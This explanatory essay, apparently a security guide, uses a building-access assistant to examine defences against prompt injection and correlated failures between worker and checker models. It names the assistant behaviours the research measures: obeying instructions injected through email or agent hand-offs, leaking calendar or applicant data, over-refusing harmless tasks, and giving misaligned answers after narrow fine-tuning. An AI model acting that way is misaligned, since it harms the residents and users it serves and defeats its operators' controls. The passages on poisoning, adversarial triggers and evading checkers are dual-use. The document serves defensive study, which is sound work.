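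Private information can leak between roles in the same way. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that arranged meetings by email and could read its user's calendar. When the simulated correspondent replied with an injected request for the calendar, the assistant leaked private entries in 63% of the email threads. It needed the calendar to find a free hour, but nothing restricted it to that use.

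### Why the model can't reliably ignore the instruction

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, an older attack on databases. For example, a website might ask for a surname and paste the answer into a database command. An attacker types part of a command instead, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname separately so that the database treats the surname as data, whatever it contains.

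David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from all the preceding text, and nothing inside it separates commands from data. Developers can mark the email as data, and suppliers can train models to prioritise the developer's instructions. These measures make attacks harder but don't create the boundary that a parameterised query provides.

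David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a language model. David C advises planning for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the system's owner can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

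Recent models are much better than earlier ones at ignoring injected instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases against each of five models. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks in the same test environment, which may partly explain its low rate.

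A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, however, because real attackers can change their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise each attack over six rounds, guided only by how often earlier versions had succeeded. PIGuard, an injection-detection filter, had blocked every fixed attack on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the attacks succeeded after revision. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the attacks in their test, since large-scale testing with adaptive attacks has broken every leading model examined. Better models make a successful attack less likely, but systems still need to limit what it can reach.

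### Matching privileges to the source of the text

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule extends naturally to several parties. If the assistant has the set of permissions A, and its context includes text from parties with permissions P₁ to Pₙ, then the request should be able to use only

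A ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ,

which means the permissions that all of them share. A stranger isn't allowed to unlock the street door, so one email from a stranger removes the unlock command from the request.

This rule makes a single conversation for all three roles impractical. Once a stranger's email is in the context, the assistant can't open the door for a tenant until the application starts a new context. A stranger isn't allowed to read the rest of the inbox either, so a strict reading of the rule requires a separate request for each email.

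The rule is harder to apply to the door role, which exists to let some visitors in. The visitor at the intercom has no permission to unlock the door, so a model that processes the visitor's words shouldn't have that permission either. It has to come from someone else, such as a manager who has put the visitor's name and a one-time code on a list. The model can extract the name and code the visitor gives from the conversation. A deterministic check then compares them with the list, and the program sends the unlock command only if both match.

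David C puts more weight on safeguards like this than on keeping malicious text away from the model. The same program can limit a code to one door and one afternoon, and refuse to accept it twice. Clever wording can't change those limits. But fixed rules cover only what the developer foresaw. A paramedic won't have a code, so the application needs another route for emergencies, such as immediately calling someone who can open the door.

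### The two-model pattern

Willison proposed a more general arrangement in 2023. It uses a privileged model, which can choose actions but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program passes information between them. For the maintenance email, it works like this:

1. The manager asks for a summary of the day's emails. The privileged model receives this request and generates a call to the mailbox reader.
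2. The program fetches the email and stores it under a label, EMAIL_1. The privileged model receives the label but not the text.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of EMAIL_1. The program sends the text to the quarantined model.
4. The program stores the result as SUMMARY_1 and displays it to the manager. The privileged model never receives the summary's text.

The injected instruction reaches only the quarantined model. If that model outputs "unlock the street door", the phrase appears as text in a summary, and no program acts on it.

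The attacker can still corrupt the summary. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that a quarantined model can also reveal any sensitive data it has received, or write a new injection into its output. The summariser should therefore receive only the email, not the list of residents. The manager also needs to know that summaries contain outsiders' claims, because one could include a convincing request to open the door by hand.

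This isolation also has a practical drawback. The privileged model can't respond to the content of an email it never reads. If a contractor emails to report a smell of gas, the model can't decide to call the manager at once.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, which extends the two-model pattern. Its privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before either model reads any untrusted data. This separates control flow (which actions run, and in what order) from data flow (how information moves through those actions).

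Suppose the manager says, "Let the lift engineer in at the time given in today's email." The privileged model might write:

```
email = read_mailbox("lift engineer", today)
time = quarantined_model("Find the arrival time", email)
unlock("street door", time)
```

The email can't make this program open a second door, because the program already specifies the only door it will open. But a malicious email could change the time from 2 p.m. to 3 a.m. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, therefore tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before each action. The building's policy might allow a time taken from an email only if it falls within working hours.

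A program can also include alternatives, such as calling the manager if an email reports a gas leak. The email then influences which alternative runs but can't add a new one. An attacker who falsely reports a leak can trigger a phone call, which is much less serious than opening the door.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised ones. Even without security policies, it cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still succeeded exploited the way agents passed text to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction, which the coordinator copied into its request to the messaging agent along with the summary. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted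 and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

The same thing could happen in the building if a coordinator pasted an email summary into its instructions to the door agent. Even if each agent followed CaMeL's rules, the stranger's words would reach the door agent as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such multi-agent system has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their proof works because a user can always ask for something that requires one agent to put its results into another's instructions. They fix this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded.

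CaMeL makes assistants less useful, partly because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. On a set of professional tasks for several agents, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, though only by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary performance on four of their five models. CaMeL also uses more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task with GPT-4o required 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

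Protection also depends heavily on the security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes new runs of CaMeL with the model MiMo-v2.5. With policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks collapsed.

Fixing the plan in advance also fails if the user's request lets the untrusted text determine the actions. One task in those runs was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read the file and ran whichever tools were listed there, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the actions. Open-ended requests are also risky when no defence is in place. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two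 more specific kinds of request. It is therefore safer for the manager to ask the assistant to summarise the maintenance emails than to ask it to deal with them.

### Simpler patterns for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. They describe six designs that follow this principle, including the two-model pattern and writing a program in advance, as CaMeL does. The other four are simpler, and each could suit part of the building assistant's work.

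| Pattern | Possible use in the building | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a tenant's message into one command from a fixed list and never receives the result | Cause the wrong command on the list to run |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to reading the inbox and sending a digest before it reads any email | Change what the digest says |
| Map-reduce | A separate request classifies each email as urgent or not, and a program collects the answers | Get their own email misclassified |
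| Context minimisation | The model turns a tenant's question into a handbook search, and the application deletes the question before the model writes a reply | Influence which passages the search finds |

The paper supports these patterns by working through ten applications, not by measuring attacks. It mainly claims that developers can secure an assistant for a particular application, but that an assistant that must handle any task is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. For the building, this means the developer can use one general-purpose model for all three roles without giving every role the freedom of a general-purpose assistant. The summariser can follow a fixed plan, and the door role can choose from a short list of actions.

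### Passing on facts instead of text

A fixed plan or an unreadable label is too restrictive when the next action depends on what an email says. Jacob and colleagues address this with type-directed privilege separation, in which the quarantined model can send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list.

For the lift email, the quarantined model might return the fault type "lift", an urgency of 6 out of 10 and the time slot "Tuesday 14:00". The privileged model can use these to propose an appointment. None of these fields can hold the instruction to unlock the door. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, because an attacker might otherwise spell out a message in a long series of numbers.

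They compared protected and unprotected versions of three assistants:

| Assistant | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Meeting scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The protection did not reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers and times captured most of what mattered. It reduced performance much more in bug fixing, where the written reports contained details that the fixed fields left out. Maintenance emails probably include both kinds of information. A proposed appointment fits easily into a field, but a tenant's account of a strange noise in the pipes may not.

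The developer also has to decide which fields to include, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to choose them for bug fixing. Their design requires at least two agents, which adds to the running cost. Its security results are more convincing than those of a filter that stopped the same attacks, because the fields cannot hold an instruction, however it is worded. But an attacker can still put false values in them. For example, a reviewer can rate a bad product 10 out of 10, and a stranger can pose as a lift engineer and request a Tuesday appointment.

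### What separate requests to the same model can and can't prevent

None of these designs requires two different models. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model for planning and for reading untrusted text in their main tests, and CaMeL still blocked nearly all the attacks. This works because the application grants permissions to each request rather than to the model, so it can withhold the unlock command from the request that contains the email and provide it only in a separate request that doesn't.

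But the model may still make the same mistakes in both requests. If it takes a forged letterhead for a real one when it summarises an email, it may well do so again when it checks the sender in another request. Separate permissions prevent the summary request from opening the door, but they don't make the sender check independent of the summary.

### When false information opens the door

An attacker may not need to inject an instruction. Suppose an email that appears to come from the lift company says that an engineer, K. Marsh, will arrive at 2 p.m. The quarantined model extracts the name and time accurately, and the application adds Marsh to the list of expected visitors and replies with a one-time code. At 2 p.m. a stranger gives that name and code at the intercom, the deterministic check finds a match, and the door opens.

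The mistake in this case was letting an unverified email change the visitor list. The models did not follow a hidden instruction, and the check worked as the developer intended. Anyone who can add a visitor can in effect open the door later, so adding a visitor needs the same protection as the unlock command.

Choi and colleagues tested several defences against attacks that disguise an outsider's text as trustworthy data, such as the record of who sent a message. An assistant running GPT-5.2 followed ordinary injected instructions in only 0.2% of cases, but the disguised data misled it in 49.1%. The two-model pattern reduced the latter figure to 25.0%. The remaining attacks succeeded because the quarantined model still extracted false values and the assistant acted on them.

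CaMeL with its normal policies did little better, letting 23.1% of attacks through. The researchers found a bug that removed the labels marking some data as untrusted. In its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. Progent, a system that restricts an assistant's actions with policies, kept that share at 81.4% but let 22.2% of attacks through.

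For the building, a narrow rule may be less work than strictly tracking everything. The application could hold any visitor's entry request whose details came from an email until the manager has confirmed the visit by calling the contractor on a number already on file. The confirmation screen should show the sender's address as the mail server recorded it, not the model's account of the sender, because the approval messages in Choi and colleagues' demonstrations repeated the model's mistakes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so the manager should have to confirm only requests that affect who can enter. In a block that expects a few contractors a week, the manager would need to make a few short calls.

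## When the same model does the work and checks it

A developer who doesn't want to rely on one model's decision about the door can add a second check, and the easiest way is to use the same model again. The application sends it the proposed decision in another request, asks whether opening the door is safe, and unlocks the door only if the answer is yes. How much this helps depends on how often the model corrects its first mistake instead of repeating it.

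### How often both fail

Call the request that proposes a decision the worker and the request that reviews it the checker. Suppose that, among visitors who should stay outside, the worker wrongly proposes to admit a fraction p and the checker would wrongly approve a fraction q. If they failed independently, both would fail on a fraction pq. The correlation coefficient r is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the worker and checker fail on exactly the same visitors. The chance that both fail is

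P(both) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If the worker and the checker each fail on 5% of visitors and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of visitors, or one in 400. If their failures have a correlation of r = 0.5, the share where both fail rises to 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02625, or about 2.6% (one in 38). The checker then misses more than half of the worker's mistakes, even though it judges 95% of these visitors correctly.

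A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. One that wrongly approves 20% of these visitors but fails independently of the worker would leave a joint failure rate of only 1%. This advantage soon disappears if their failures remain somewhat correlated. A checker that fails 10% of the time, with a correlation of r = 0.3, leaves a joint failure rate of 2.5%, almost the same as the more accurate one.

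Independent failures also lock out more residents. Suppose the worker and checker each wrongly reject 5% of residents, and the door opens only if both approve. About 7.4% of residents are locked out when r = 0.5, but 9.75% are locked out when failures are independent, because the errors overlap less. The developer can reduce these lockouts by sending disagreements to the manager instead of keeping the door shut.

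### Why attackers can beat the average

All these figures are averages over some set of visitors, and an attacker doesn't behave like an average visitor. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes the chance that several classifiers all fail on a randomly drawn input from the chance that they all fail on one particular input. An attacker who finds a message that gets past both the worker and the checker can send it again, and it may work nearly every time, even if the average joint failure rate is only 0.25%.

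Correlated errors also help an attacker find a working message sooner. Someone trying messages at random would need about 38 attempts on average at the correlated rate of 2.6%, compared with 400 at the independent rate of 0.25%. Real attackers can do better than random by learning from each refusal, as Ma and colleagues showed when they revised attacks that a filter had always blocked. Limiting failed attempts at the intercom therefore helps, and it helps more if the checker is independent.

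The distinction matters for honest visitors too. Cohen and colleagues separate joint failures caused by chance in training, which another training run may avoid, from those caused by gaps in the training data, which it won't. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a certain group and the training data cover 1,000 people chosen at random. The chance that the data include nobody from the group is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 5,000 people, it falls to 0.7%. At the intercom, every model trained on the same recordings might misunderstand a resident with a rare speech impairment. The paper's proofs concern simple classifiers, and suppliers of language models don't choose their data at random, but in either case extra copies of a model can't make up for missing data.

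### How similar different models' mistakes are

Replacing the checker with a different model should help if different models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models and three datasets. Two of the datasets came from public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 had answered 14,042. For the third dataset, 20 models scored 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description.

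Two accurate models often agree because both are right. So the researchers looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong answers each, so random choices would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices.

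Models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and about 2 points more often on Helm. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. A developer who switches to another company's best model may therefore gain less independence than intended.

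Models sold under different brand names can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges of other models' answers, with each judge treating its own answers as correct. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A model that screens incoming requests has the same weakness if it would also have believed the false claims in a request.

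These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed. They are not values of r, because the formula requires how often both fail. The difference matters in the door example, where "unlock" is the only wrong answer for someone who should stay outside, so two models that both fail always give the same answer, however rarely that happens.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r directly. Nine models from seven families each judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar measurements for a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked machine-made labels for online shopping.

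| Study | r, same family | r, different families | Both fail, same family | Both fail, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.8% | 1.9% |

The last two columns apply the formula to a worker and checker that each fail 5% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, since Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the questions and r could be quite different for door decisions. Still, using a checker from a different model family removes less of the joint failure than one might hope. Kohli compared only two same-family pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

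Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem when their errors are correlated. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, and adding any number of models with the same correlation would not raise that above 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected if the models had failed independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but that panel outperformed each of its members.

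The figure for forecasting is even higher, but it needs more careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The events took place between 2019 and 2025, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were correct and more than 95% confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, up from 0.77. The filter misses answers that only one or two of the models had learned.

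Spiro's definition of error is a bigger obstacle to using the result here. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so every model's error contains the same outcome. If two forecasters answered 50% to everything, their errors would have a correlation of 1 without the forecasters sharing any particular misconception. The figures suggest that asking all three models adds little to asking one, but they can't be used as r in the formula for two yes-or-no failures.

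### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Two models can fail together because some cases are hard for any model. Suppose 90% of unsafe requests are obvious, and neither the worker nor the checker ever fails on them. On the remaining 10%, each fails half the time, independently of the other. Each then has an overall failure rate of 5%, and both fail on 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5% of requests. The correlation between their failures is r ≈ 0.47, even though the models have no shared fault.

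Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection against earlier studies, including one by Kim and colleagues that Garg also worked on. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline the analyst chooses.

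Measured excess agreement also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost none, because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the group has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. The similarity became visible when models from other companies were added. On Hugging Face, clusters remained even under a more flexible analysis, and they matched the models' developers better than the subjects the models were good at, so some shared failure seems real there. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the same was true for Helm.

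Kohli avoided part of this problem by using human disagreement to measure difficulty. On the main set of questions, difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent voting would have achieved, or 14% with a finer scale. The two results can both be right, because a question that people find easy may be hard for every current model.

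The developer needs to know what causes the joint failures to choose a remedy, although 2.5% of unsafe requests get through whatever the cause, so the building's residents face the same risk. If the fault lies in one model's training, a model from a different supplier may help. If the requests are hard because the evidence is poor, the developer needs better evidence, such as a one-time code, which another model reading the same message is unlikely to provide.

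### Can a model check its own work?

Early evidence for self-checking was encouraging. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) took 100 harmful requests, added text designed to overcome a model's refusals, and sent them to three small open models. In a separate request, a model classified the user's message, the reply or both as safe or unsafe, and the application refused anything classified as unsafe. Without a checker, 95% of attacks on the model Vicuna succeeded. None succeeded when Vicuna checked either the message or the reply alone, and 3% succeeded when it checked both together.

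The worker and checker shared all their weights in that test but rarely failed together, probably because the added text was tuned to make the model comply, while the checker had a different task, classification. The checker was also cautious. Vicuna wrongly flagged 91% of harmless messages with a meaningless string attached, compared with 2% of ordinary harmless messages. The main test also used attacks aimed only at the worker. When the researchers targeted the checker too, more attacks got through, though fewer than with no checker. The security company HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that when the same model serves as both worker and judge, an attacker can compromise both in the same way.

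More recent work on ordinary mistakes is less favourable to self-checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine kinds of problem, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model solved each problem and another decided whether to accept the answer. They measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct. For example, if 80% of all answers are correct and 90% of accepted answers are correct, the benefit is 10 percentage points.

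Checking a model's answers helped most when the checker came from another model family and least when the checker was the same model. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Stronger models tended to be better at checking other families' work but gained little from checking their own, possibly because they already check it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

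The type of task also mattered. Checkers helped most with problems like Sudoku, where checking a finished answer is much easier than finding one. They helped less with factual questions, where recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. The door role involves both kinds of task. Comparing a visitor's code with a list resembles checking a Sudoku, but deciding whether a plausible stranger works for the lift company is closer to a factual question, and asking the same model again adds no knowledge.

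### Checking in the same conversation

The same model can judge an action differently depending on where the check takes place. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of code and other actions, both in the conversation where the model had produced the action and in a new one. Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct in the original conversation. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction when they rated it in the original conversation. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original.

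The bias was strongest for bad actions, which made the ratings less useful. When the model rated code in a new conversation, it scored a randomly chosen correct piece higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its code in a follow-up message, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably help. Telling it in a new conversation that the code was its own made little difference, so the bias seems to come from having its earlier output in the conversation, not from knowing who wrote it.

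A developer could easily overlook this bias because it was often weak or absent when a model rated another model's actions. A checker tested on a fixed set of examples can therefore look more reliable than it is in use. The building's developer should test the checker on decisions that the assistant itself has just made. Khullar and colleagues studied short, simple tasks, and the effect could be larger or smaller in long conversations. They suggest sending the action to the checker in a new conversation, which takes little effort.

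### Choosing a checker that fails differently

A new conversation removes one cause of correlated failure but leaves the shared weights. Other remedies address other causes:

| Checker | Shared cause of failure it can reduce | What can still defeat both worker and checker |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another supplier | Faults in one model's weights or training | Hard cases, and gaps in data that both suppliers use |
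| A specialised model | Faults that come from general training | Inputs unlike its training examples |
| A model that sees less untrusted text | Responses to the attacker's wording | False facts that reach both |
| A deterministic check | Responses to wording, and faults in the weights | False records, and mistakes in the rule |

Using a checker from **another supplier** is easy to arrange through a second account, and Lu and colleagues' results support it. The correlations in Kohli and *SynthAVE* suggest a modest gain, which a drop in accuracy could cancel out. Kim and colleagues found this trade-off when they used their CV scores to simulate a job market. Employers collectively hired the best candidates when each used a recent, accurate model, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did. The developer should therefore test pairs of models on the same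 door requests and count their joint failures, rather than choose a checker by its individual score or its supplier's name.

A checker trained for a single task can have different weaknesses from the model doing the work, but they may be worse. Brown and colleagues compared Llama Guard 2, a version of Llama 3 trained to detect unsafe content, with an ordinary Llama 3 model. When each checked both the message and the reply from Vicuna, another model, 21% of the attacks got past Llama Guard 2 and 1% got past the ordinary model. OpenAI's moderation service at the time missed 83%. The researchers suggest that specialised training had made Llama Guard 2 more likely to misjudge unnatural-looking text. These are 2024 products, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but a developer still has to test a specialised checker on hostile inputs as well as ordinary ones.

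Showing the checker only the worker's reply, and not the visitor's message, makes it harder for an attacker to reach the checker, although a manipulated worker can still copy the attacker's text into its reply. When Brown and colleagues tested this, it didn't improve the results against attacks aimed at the worker. With GPT-4 as the checker and Vicuna as the worker, 7% of attacks succeeded when the checker saw only the reply, and none did when it saw only the message.

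At the door, the application could close that route by giving the checker only a few fixed fields, such as the hour, the door and whether the code is valid. The checker would then miss a visitor changing their story during the conversation. It would also approve the false K. Marsh, whose name and code are on the list because someone believed a forged email.

A deterministic program can compare the code with the list. Its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the visitor is, and it shares no weights with the worker. Neither Brown nor Lu and their colleagues compared such a program with a model as the checker, so the argument for it is based on how it works. It suits conditions that the developer can state exactly.

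Programs can share mistakes too, particularly when programmers write them from the same specification. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson gave 27 programmers the specification for a missile-defence program that decides whether to launch an interceptor. The programmers worked separately, but their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems from several suppliers writing in three programming languages. At least two of the 48 programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, and some pairs from different suppliers failed on exactly the same cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure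 Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that most research on AI-written code measures correctness, quality or variety, none of which shows whether separate programs fail independently.

Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote. Average failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed most of the errors that only one program made, but not those that two members of a group shared.

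The building's developer could have the same problem if they ask the general-purpose model to write the program that checks its decisions. Suppose the house rules admit contractors "during working hours", and it's unclear whether that includes Saturday. The model might treat Saturday as a working day both in the program and in its decisions about visitors. The manager can prevent that mistake by writing the days and hours into the rules.

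## When one fault, update or outage affects every role

The building assistant's three roles can all get worse at once, even if no attacker sends it anything, because they all depend on the same model. The model may have had a flaw since its training, someone may change it to suit one role, or the supplier may stop providing it.

### Single points of failure and choke points

If the assistant's models run on a supplier's computers, the building's internet connection can be a single point of failure, just as a shared model can. Using more models doesn't remove that risk.

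In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues compared the security role of foundation models to that of operating systems. Many programs depend on one operating system, so a flaw in it can expose them all, and attackers have a strong incentive to find one. But its maker can spend far more on security than the maker of any single program. If the maker secures it well, the operating system becomes a security choke point, a well-defended component that protects everything built on it. They suggested that foundation models could do the same, and cited research in which a model trained to resist adversarial examples kept its resistance after developers adapted it to other tasks. They added that applications would still need their own protections.

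Whether sharing a model helps depends on how many separate models an attacker would otherwise have to defeat. Suppose four separate models each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, independently of one another. The chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%, and the chance that all four do is one in 100 million. A shared model with a 2% chance of a flaw is weaker than any of the four, but it is safer if each of them can read the list of residents, because a flaw in any one would expose the list. If an attacker has to get past all four models to open the door, the shared model is far worse. Real models' flaws aren't fully independent, so the advantage of separate models is smaller than in this example.

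### Faults inherited from training

A fault can enter a model through poisoned training data. Bommasani and colleagues warned that suppliers were collecting text from the web with little checking, so an attacker could plant malicious examples that affected every application built on the model. In one experiment they cite, a few malicious files made a code-completion system based on GPT-2 suggest insecure code.

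An attacker may also find a weakness they did not plant. Bommasani and colleagues describe a short piece of text that could make GPT-2 produce a chosen output when added to any input. If the building's model had a similar weakness, an attacker could search for the text in the tenants' chat, where failed attempts attract little attention, then use it at the door.

Private data can spread in the same way. If a property company trains a model on tenants' records and the model memorises some of them, any role might reveal them, including roles that never needed them.

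Bommasani and colleagues were mainly concerned with separate models adapted from a common base, where further training might weaken an inherited fault. The building's roles use identical weights, so each role has the fault at full strength. One of Westerhoff and colleagues' sticky-note results suggested that faults can also pass between separate models.

### When training for one job changes another

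Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on examples of a particular job. The building's developer might fine-tune the model on several thousand old maintenance emails to improve its summaries, then use the new version for all three roles to avoid maintaining two models. Training on the emails could then also change the model's decisions about whom to let into the building, because the same weights produce both.

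In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with an undisclosed security hole. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, one model listed leading Nazis. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

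In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who worked on the study, described its controls. When the researchers removed the security holes from the training code, the harmful answers disappeared. They also mostly disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and giving it to an unsuspecting user seems to matter.

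*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Evans said that the insecure code generally affected weaker models less, perhaps because they didn't recognise what was wrong with it, but that other harmful datasets did affect them.

Follow-up studies have measured how often this happens:

- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Each answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial one and 27.3% for the sports one.
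- *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found rates between 16.7% and 35% across four models and three datasets. Fine-tuning on well-behaved examples rarely caused misaligned answers.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can produce the same effect as training on example answers.

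Researchers don't fully understand why such narrow training has such broad effects. Evans suggested that an assistant that is malicious only about code seldom appears in the text models learn from, while a generally malicious assistant is more familiar and explains the training examples just as well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that the general form of misalignment fitted the training examples better than the narrow form and was more stable when researchers disturbed the model. Training could produce the narrow form, but only with an added penalty for departing from the original model's outputs.

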